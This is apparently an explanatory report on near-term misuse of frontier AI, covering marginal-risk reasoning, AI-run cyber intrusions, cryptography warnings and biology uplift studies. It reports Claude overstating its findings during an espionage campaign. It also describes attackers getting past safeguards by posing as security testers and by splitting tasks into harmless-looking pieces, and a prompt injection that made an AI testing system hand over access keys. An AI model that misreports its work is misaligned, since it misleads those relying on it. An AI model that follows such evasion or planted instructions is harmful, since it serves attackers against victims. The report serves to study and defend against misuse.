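# Near-term misuse of frontier AI and when to set norms against it

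## What misuse of frontier AI means and how capability becomes harm

Misuse of frontier AI is the deliberate use of the most capable general-purpose AI models, by a person, a group or a state, to cause harm. Scammers use AI to clone the voice of a victim's relative, hackers use models to carry out parts of a break-in, and developers worry that someone will get a model's help with a biological weapon. Concern about such uses is decades old. It reached lawmakers, business leaders and the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, as Goldstein and Sastry recount in *The PPOu Framework* (2024), a guide to judging how likely a given misuse is. Models have improved a great deal since then, and much of the argument is now about which kinds of misuse will become serious in the next few years, and whether developers and governments should agree on rules before that happens or wait until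 there is harm to learn from.

### The terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, code or laboratory instructions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so it loses that status as newer models overtake it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor on AI rules, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of frontier models, but newer models have since overtaken both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by what models can do rather than by a fixed threshold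 of model size or computing power.

Much of the recorded misuse involved models slightly less capable than the best ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable classes.

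Misuse requires intent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes misuse from malfunction and systemic risk. In a malfunction, a system fails or behaves in harmful ways that nobody wanted. Systemic risk comes from wide adoption and includes job losses. The report treats loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a kind of malfunction. These categories can overlap, since a model that can break into a protected network is dangerous both in a criminal's hands and if it goes wrong by itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, offers a workable test, which counts a harm as misuse if it requires a human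 to use AI as a weapon.

A norm is a shared expectation about what developers, users or states should do, whether or not the law requires it. One example is that developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A norm becomes a standard once someone writes it precisely enough to check compliance, which in this example means specifying which tests to run, who runs them and what result is good enough. Many norms against misuse concern safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as model refusals, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring and identity checks. "Near term" here means from now, the end of 2026, to about the end of 2029, except where a forecaster uses another period.

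### From capability to harm

A model's dangerous ability harms nobody until someone uses it. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the likelihood of misuse depends not only on the model but also on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved, which are hard for outsiders to find out. An attack first needs someone willing to carry it out, and AI can affect that willingness because a person who would have dismissed an attack as beyond them may now try it. Bengio and colleagues judge that some of the criminals now stealing data would probably not have launched their attacks without AI.

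That person then needs access. Most frontier models run on their developer's computers, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. This control is imperfect. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a victim's access key to an AI service and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. But the control does help. Bengio and colleagues mention experimental malware that is easy to disrupt because it calls an AI service while it runs, so the provider can suspend the account. Developers lack this control over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards and work offline, and the developer cannot recall the files.

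Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply someone does a harmful task with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The cleanest way to measure it is an uplift study, in which researchers give the same task to people with an AI model and to people with, say, only an internet connection, then compare results. For weapons, they usually have to substitute a harmless task of similar difficulty, because the real one could break the law or spread dangerous knowledge.

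The danger from AI uplift depends on which part of an attack it helps with, as well as on its size. Suppose an attack needs two steps to work, an easy one that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one that succeeds 2% of the time (the numbers are invented). The whole attack then succeeds 1.8% of the time. An AI that makes the easy step foolproof raises this to 2%, while one that doubles the hard step's chance of success raises it to 3.6%. A model can therefore give accurate and alarming answers about a weapon and still add little danger, if the answers only help with steps that were already easy.

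A model cannot supply everything that misuse requires. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs equipment and regulated materials, and has to carry out difficult procedures by hand; experts disagree about how much these barriers still hold novices back. A propagandist has to get messages in front of people, which often costs more than writing them. Lists of such obstacles go out of date quickly, though. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, reported that AI systems could not reliably complete a long, multi-stage cyberattack without human help. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

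Defences can act at any point on the path from capability to harm. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, describes a "Misuse Chain" with three places to intervene. With pornographic fakes of real people, a developer can block its image model from producing sexual pictures, which cuts off the capability. A social network can find the fakes and stop people from sharing them, which limits the harm. Courts can punish the makers, which may deter others. Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later interventions where these suffice, because the early ones are blunt. A text model that refuses everything to do with violence, for example, also refuses to help a novelist write a violent scene. They accept early interventions where the possible harm is severe and the later ones work poorly.

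Defenders use AI as well. A model that can find software flaws can help attackers exploit them or help maintainers patch them first. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues could not say which side would gain more.

### Attempts, successes and marginal risk

All of this bears on two quantities, how many people try and how often a try works:

expected successful attacks = attempts × chance of success

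Marginal risk is the difference between the expected number of successful attacks a year with AI and the number without it. Suppose that without AI, attackers make 100 attempts a year and 1% succeed, which gives 1 expected success. With AI, they make 300 attempts and 2% succeed, which gives 6. The marginal risk is then 5 expected successful attacks a year.

AI can raise the number of attempts or the success rate. In the example, tripling the attempts alone would give 3 successes, and doubling the success rate alone would give 2. Of the five additional successes, two come from the extra attempts, one comes from the higher success rate, and two happen only because both changed. Cloned voices and automated messages mainly increase attempts, since one criminal can reach many more people. Expert help with a failing laboratory procedure mainly raises the success rate. An evaluation that measures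 only whether the model makes a given attacker more skilful will miss the increase in attempts.

The difference can also be negative. If defenders in the same example use AI to lower the success rate to 0.2%, 300 attempts yield 0.6 expected successes, fewer than before AI was available.

The formula counts attacks but leaves out their size, whereas risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Comparing a thousand small frauds with one engineered epidemic requires multiplying each count by the damage per successful attack, and for the epidemic that damage is mostly guesswork.

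Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This avoids blaming AI for information that any library holds. But when Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk for the release of a particular model, the baseline includes the AI models already available, which can understate the combined risk of successive releases. If five releases each raise expected attacks by a fifth, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply expected attacks by about two and a half.

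### How strong the evidence is for each kind of misuse

Goldstein and Sastry sort evidence about misuse into three kinds: plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, even once. Performance is how well it does it compared with other methods and with unaided people. Observed use is whether anyone does it in practice. Each kind of evidence has gaps. A tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Evidence of observed use leaves out whatever attackers manage to hide, and companies publish only a selection of cases. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

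In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on the first edition of the international report, sorted AI risks into those with clear and established evidence of harm and those with unclear but growing evidence. The table compares how they classified the main kinds of misuse with what Bengio and colleagues found eight months later.

| Kind of misuse | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Established harm | Well documented; little systematic data on how common or severe |
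| Sexual imagery without consent; child sexual abuse material | Established harm | Well documented; little systematic data on how common or severe |
| Hacking | Growing evidence | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI; effect on the overall number and severity of attacks uncertain |
| Biological attack | Growing evidence | Models match or beat experts on many relevant tests; evidence of real help to novices mixed |
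| Manipulation of public opinion | On neither list | Documented, not yet widespread |

Hacking has moved into the group of established harms since Anthropic disclosed operations in September 2026 that included espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments. Biological attack has not made the same move, although Anthropic counts biological misuse among the activity it disrupted, so there is some observed use. The evidence Bengio and colleagues weigh on how much AI helps a biological attacker comes from tests and uplift studies, and it is incomplete. In 2025, some experts reading such partial evidence thought the risks in the "growing" group were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. "Established" means only that the harm happens and that AI plays a part in it. Nobody has good figures for how many scams AI adds to those that would have happened anyway,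 so even for established harms the marginal risk is largely unmeasured.

Anthropic sorts by the activity it finds on its own services, under seven headings:

- hacking
- fraud, including scams
- campaigns to influence opinion
- surveillance of people such as dissidents
- misuse of biology
- work on conventional weapons
- distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs)

### When to set a norm

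A norm against a given misuse can be set before the misuse is possible, after it becomes possible but before the first serious case, or after that case. The timing determines what evidence the norm's writers can have. Plausibility and performance can be tested before a model's release, but use can be observed only afterward, so a government that insists on evidence from observed use has chosen to act after misuse begins. It is also hard to tell when a misuse becomes possible, because a model may have an ability that tests fail to reveal. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

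Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act early, they may adopt and entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition, in a passage quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, described the risk of waiting more strongly, saying that a sudden leap in capability could make mitigation impossible.

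Setting rules too early and setting them too late both carry risks, and there are concrete cases of each. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers later found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers. The training threshold does not count this computation, so the rules may now miss some of the models they were meant to cover. Open-weight releases show the risk of acting too late, because no later rule can undo them.

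Part of the slowness is institutional. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private, victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it, and major laws take years to pass. Better reporting would help with all of that, but much less with rare attacks. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten groups attempt a biological attack over some period, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that none succeeds is about 90%. If AI doubles each group's odds, that chance is still about 82%. Since the most likely outcome in both cases is no successful attack, seeing none is weak evidence about whether the danger has doubled.

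## Cyberattacks

Hacking is common, so it leaves more evidence than rarer kinds of attack. Since late 2025, developers have published detailed accounts of hackers who used their models. These accounts show which parts of a break-in AI now carries out and which parts people do themselves.

### The stages of an intrusion

In an intrusion, attackers find a target, break into its computer network, move from the first machine to more valuable ones and take data, all while trying to stay hidden. Much of what outsiders know about AI's role in intrusions comes from two Anthropic reports. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers one operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, and a September 2026 report covers several later groups.

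People usually choose the target. In the Chinese campaign, an operator entered a target and Claude then catalogued its systems, working on several organisations at once with almost no guidance. Some groups have partly automated this choice too. Anthropic describes one whose software continuously searched the internet and used the findings from each round to add targets to the next.

Attackers get in with a stolen login or through a flaw in the victim's software. AI now helps with both. It can write and send deceptive emails, find flaws and write code to exploit them. In one example from the Chinese campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an attack and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

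Once inside, attackers have to navigate an unfamiliar network, which used to take experience. Claude tried stolen logins on one system after another and recorded what each login gave access to. People approved the use of the logins and decided whether to enter the most sensitive systems. Less skilled operators now leave most of this stage to the model. Anthropic found that criminals often set a general goal, such as retrieving a certain kind of data, without understanding the victim's network.

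Stealing data involves sorting as well as copying, because a database may hold millions of records when a spy wants only a few hundred. In another example from the Chinese campaign, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep. Criminals also decide themselves how to turn stolen data into money, rather than leaving that to the AI.

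Defenders worry that AI makes it easier for attackers to stay hidden. Security software recognises malicious programs by their known features, so each new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time on new tools. The Russian espionage group described in the September 2026 report used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its programs, and to rewrite any detected program until it went unnoticed. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

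In the Chinese campaign, Claude often overstated its findings. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. In November 2025, Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has since become smaller, because at least one later group had its software automatically test whether each reported way into a system worked.

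### The documented operations

Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. Humans did the rest, including making the decisions to attack, to use stolen logins and to take particular data.

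The group got past Claude's safeguards in two ways. Its operators said they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences, which is a real and legal job. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. A model that judges one request at a time can miss such an attack, and the sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed the group.

The table sets this campaign beside four operations from the September 2026 report.

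| Operation | Reach | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached | 80–90% of the tactical work | Chose targets; approved each escalation |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran deceptive email campaigns, sorted stolen data, rebuilt detected programs | Made each targeting decision; refined the agents' instructions |
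| Affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | One software supplier breached, with data from about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work | Set goals; handled extortion |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for software flaws around the clock | Built the system; took part in break-ins |
| Lone French-speaking activist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Scouted targets, reviewed code, helped write tools | Chose political targets; published the data |

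The Russian group mostly targeted Ukrainian officials and military drone makers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic considers the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group.

ShinyHunters affiliates steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. After breaking into a software supplier, one affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. In another case, an affiliate used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. AI accounts for much of that speed but less of the number of victims, because anyone who breaks into a supplier that holds data for 200 customers can reach the data of all 200, with or without AI.

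AI autonomy mainly lets the same people run more operations at once. High autonomy does not make an individual operation especially harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### What one developer can see

Anthropic selected the cases above. Its report *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The report matches each account's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score.

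Most of these users, about 67%, used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. But use shifted towards the later stages of an attack over the year. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The study also found that investigators can no longer judge hackers' skill by the range of techniques they use. The least skilled users in the sample used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The Chinese campaign used 30. Many medium-risk accounts used a similar number, but the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 because its operators had connected the stages so that the model could run them almost unaided.

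The rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret because both figures are shares of detected accounts. If, hypothetically, Anthropic had banned 100 higher-risk and 200 lower-risk accounts in the first half of the year, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If 120 of the lower-risk users then gave up or moved to another company's model, the share would rise to 56% with no increase in higher-risk users. Better detection of complex attacks could also raise the share. The shift towards later stages suggests that behaviour did change, but the study cannot show how many more serious attackers there were, or whether they succeeded more often.

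The sample also includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it leaves out every attacker Anthropic missed and anyone who used other companies' models or open-weight ones. The most careful attackers are probably the most likely to be missing, so the study probably understates what the best attackers do. But banned users may use AI more heavily than the average hacker, so their habits are weak evidence about hacking as a whole.

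Lee (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24, cites a case that Google published in September 2026. An attacker who had got into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of logins in less than six hours. This fits Anthropic's account of how fast attacks can now be, though it is also a case that a company chose to publish.

### Novices with AI agents

RAND, an American research institute, has run an uplift study of hacking. Participants were given a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They included novices and technically trained people, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025.

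*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots did not help participants much. The difference between people with and without AI was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, running two models available in April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions were simple and contained no real security knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

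A chatbot tells its user what to try next, but the user has to type the command, understand any error and decide what to do about it. An agent does all this itself. The first study therefore measured how well people could follow expert advice, while the second measured how well a model could act without an expert. This difference may explain why a year of progress looks like a jump from almost no help to complete success.

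But no novices took part in the second test. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could have done the same. That is plausible given how simple the instructions were, but an uplift study would have to give novices the agent and observe what they achieve. In one case, a model built on another model's earlier progress on the target system, so at least one result may look faster and cheaper than a fresh attempt would have been.

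The bigger gap is that nobody watched the target systems, cut off the intruder or repaired a flaw during the attack. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that exercises of this kind are becoming too easy to be informative and that future tests need active defenders. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many systems whose owners have not installed security updates, or will be able to very soon. The study does not show that a novice could get into a well-run bank, and the models it used are no longer the best available.

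### Whether the attacks are new

Anthropic found that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen logins, deceptive emails and flaws in outdated software, as hackers have for decades. But these attacks had become much cheaper to carry out, which changes who gets attacked.

An attack is worth a criminal's while if

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

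Suppose breaking into a small company brings in $5,000 and succeeds one time in twenty, so the average attempt earns $250 (these numbers are invented too). If an attempt takes $1,000 of skilled labour, criminals will leave small companies alone. If AI cuts the cost to $50, small companies become profitable targets, even though the payoff and the chance of success haven't changed. In the terms of the previous section, the number of attempts goes up. Anthropic expects this effect to bring more attacks on targets that used to be too small to be worth attacking.

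The claim that nothing is new also needs qualifying. The lone activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an attack that Claude helped to develop. The Chinese-speaking group's system found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. These flaws are of familiar kinds, but victims cannot install an update for a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. According to Anthropic's own account study, the standard catalogue of techniques also has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack and decides each next step. This way of organising familiar steps is new, and it lets one person do work that used to need a team.

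The same issue arose on a far larger scale on 29 October 2026, when attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans and calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history. Binance says the attackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, as reported in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). According to Lee, they exploited an engineer's laptop and weaknesses in the transaction approval system, but never obtained the secret keys that control the funds.

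Lee wrote a few days after the theft that nobody had confirmed the attackers used AI of their own, but thought it likely because the exchange was so well defended. That is a weak reason, since North Korean hackers were stealing hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency before ChatGPT existed. Ingham (2026) reports in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* that Changpeng Zhao, who founded Binance, linked AI to a rate of three or four cryptocurrency hacks a day, but his remark was about hacks in general and doesn't show how this theft happened. By contrast, the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only novelty was that the attackers turned the victim's own AI tool against it, and that none of the other steps required AI.

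Segal's reading fits the published facts best, though even hijacking a victim's AI had a smaller precedent. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the access keys it held. The group tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in four days. Such attacks work because a model that both reads documents and takes actions can follow an instruction in a document as if its owner had given it. Identity checks by the model's developer do not help, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer, so the customer has to limit what the tool may do.

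### The cryptography warning

In the misuse cases, AI made known kinds of attack cheaper. Developers testing their own unreleased models have found something that really is new.

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but recovering the primes from the result would take longer than anyone could wait. A weakness in the mathematics is a faster way to solve the hard direction. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would provide this for the most widely used methods. Governments have therefore been preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

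On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) called on the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up this switch immediately. Besides the old worry about quantum computers, it gave a new reason: AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

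This does not mean that anyone can now read encrypted messages. The NSA said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke before the companies' statement, which does not contradict them. If breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps and a newly found weakness makes the job a thousand times easier, about 2¹¹⁸ steps remain, still far too many for any computer. Outsiders cannot tell how large the real weakness is. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, but also saw no immediate threat.

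Part of the confusion came from a different result that Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's call. Its models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to independent cryptographers, this attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. The weaknesses behind the NSA's call are unrelated and do not affect the post-quantum standards, so the advice to switch still makes sense. But Anthropic said its published result lowered its long-term confidence in that family of methods. The NSA also wants systems that can change their cryptography again later, and this result is a good reason to build them that way.

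Organizations need to switch encryption soon because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already copying it. Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch and its records must stay secret for ten. Records it sends on the last day before the switch must stay secret for another ten years, so the old encryption has to hold for thirteen. The official US deadlines are 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

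No one has reported an attack that used these weaknesses, so in Goldstein and Sastry's terms the evidence is of plausibility, not observed use. It is still a warning about misuse because, as the companies point out, laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. Withholding the methods gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much.

### Who gains when both sides have AI

Early in 2026, the international safety report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. By June, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had predicted in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that attackers would have the advantage in the near term but that defences could later grow faster. Attackers gain the early advantage because AI saves them time at key stages of an attack.

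This is a forecast by a group of experts, and the theory behind it is unsettled. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments from the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. But a simple calculation shows how giving both sides equal tools can favour one of them at first.

Suppose that after someone discovers a software flaw, attackers need 30 days to build a working attack. The software's maker needs 10 days to write a fix, and customers take another 40 to install it. Customers are then exposed for 20 days, from day 30 to day 50. If both sides use AI, and the attack and the fix each take one day, customers who still need 40 days to install the fix are exposed from day 1 to day 41, twice as long as before. Installation can stay slow because AI does not by itself remove the need to test updates, approve them and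 keep systems running. If customers cut installation to five days, they are exposed for five days, compared with 20 before AI.

On this view, the National Academies' two periods differ mainly in how fast defenders act. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly argues that many organisations treat security as compliance paperwork and will therefore adopt AI slowly, which gives attackers time to exploit the delay. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that without government action, attackers could gain a decisive advantage.

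Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can examine their own systems openly, with full access to the code, while attackers have to avoid notice and get around a model's safeguards. Developers can also give defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This head start worked as intended with the cryptography findings, which the companies reported to the government before any known attack. AI also helps with investigations. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the Chinese campaign.

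These advantages go mostly to large organisations. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects the biggest ones to gain most from automated defence, and security companies with data from many clients to build the best tools. A small business or local hospital lacks the data and staff, and cheap attacks make it a more attractive target than before. Large organisations are still exposed to security failures at other companies. In the ShinyHunters case, roughly 200 customers lost data because someone broke into their supplier, regardless of how good their own security was. Galvin (2026) explains in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* that the National Academies' experts therefore want basic security to improve across society, through better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information.

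Some systems cannot be updated quickly, however much their owners spend. The NSA warns that the cryptography built into certain devices may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so owners of vulnerable devices may have to replace the hardware.

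## Biological and chemical weapons

Hackers work entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out most of a break-in. A biological attack also requires someone to produce, handle and release a pathogen or toxin, and a language model by itself can only advise on that. Much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about how much good advice helps someone who still has to do the physical work.

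### The obstacles to an attack

An attacker has to choose an agent (an organism or toxin), plan the attack, and get equipment and materials, some of which suppliers will not sell to just anyone. They then have to produce the agent in a laboratory and release it in a way that reaches people, without infecting themselves or attracting police attention. Failure at any stage can end the attempt.

Information is therefore still only one part of the problem, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued. The paper also judged that the public models of the time added nothing meaningful to what an attacker could find on the internet, but newer evidence has weakened that claim.

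Language models help most with planning, where they can explain research papers, compare methods and suggest why an experiment failed. They help less with materials, because a supplier can still refuse an order. In the laboratory, a model can give instructions and comment on a photograph, but the user has to carry out each step and notice when something looks wrong. The evidence on production and release comes from experiments with harmless substitutes and from expert judgement.

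Laboratory robots are starting to take over some of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, included a real experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot that correctly assembled DNA. This could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. For now, an attacker would also have to acquire such a robot, or use one whose owner might notice.

AI also helps some attackers more than others. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to get information and help troubleshooting failed experiments from AI but to remain limited by their own skills. An organised group can do more with the same advice because its members can pool skills and equipment. Laboratory insiders already have access to materials and have passed security checks. States gain least in relative terms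 because they start with much more expertise, but a small improvement to a well-equipped state programme could matter more than a large improvement in a novice's abilities.

### Biological design tools

Unlike chatbots, which are trained mainly on text and give advice, biological design tools are trained on protein or DNA sequences and produce predictions or new sequences. A researcher might use one to predict how a mutation changes a protein, or to design a protein that binds to a particular target. The tools are useful for making medicines and vaccines. They mostly help people who already know what to do with a sequence.

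The most advanced tools can write whole genomes. Researchers used two models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But a phage is very different from a human pathogen, which would need to multiply in people, spread between them and survive their immune defences. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in the laboratory that it worked, but they think the gap between design and physical reality is narrowing.

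Developers have less control over AI-enabled biological tools than over chatbots. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the best in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Evo 2's developers tried to make their model safer by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to make predictions about them.

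Operating these tools takes specialist knowledge, which has limited who can use them. Language models may lower that barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a study for RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that the agents could manage the first steps of operating such tools. The team recommends next testing whether agents can use the tools to design something.

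### Written and computer-based tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed, and some questions include images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. They could look things up but could not ask a colleague or a language model. OpenAI's o3, the leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

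Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score on the text-only part of the test as 21.1%, almost the same as their overall score, so the images are not what makes it hard for people. The scoring explains more of the difficulty. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets about 44%. A score twice as high can therefore come from a much smaller difference in accuracy on each statement. It is still remarkable that a general-purpose model beat specialists on the kind of question a novice would normally need a specialist to answer.

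*ABC-Bench* gives agents software and has them carry out multi-step tasks, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, rather than just answer questions. Leading models matched or exceeded experts on these tasks too.

None of this shows whether a novice could use the ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on eight sets of biology problems, with either several language models or only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and on three of those, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

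The models often did even better on their own, so some participants were making their AI's answers worse. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

### The Active Site trial

The most realistic large test so far took place in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI.

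Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they had a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included many they did not need. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

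Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal, so the result does not suggest that AI hindered people, but it does not rule out that AI helped them either. The organisers had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial could detect only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have missed it nearly two times in three.

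There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and those who succeeded tended to do so earlier. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

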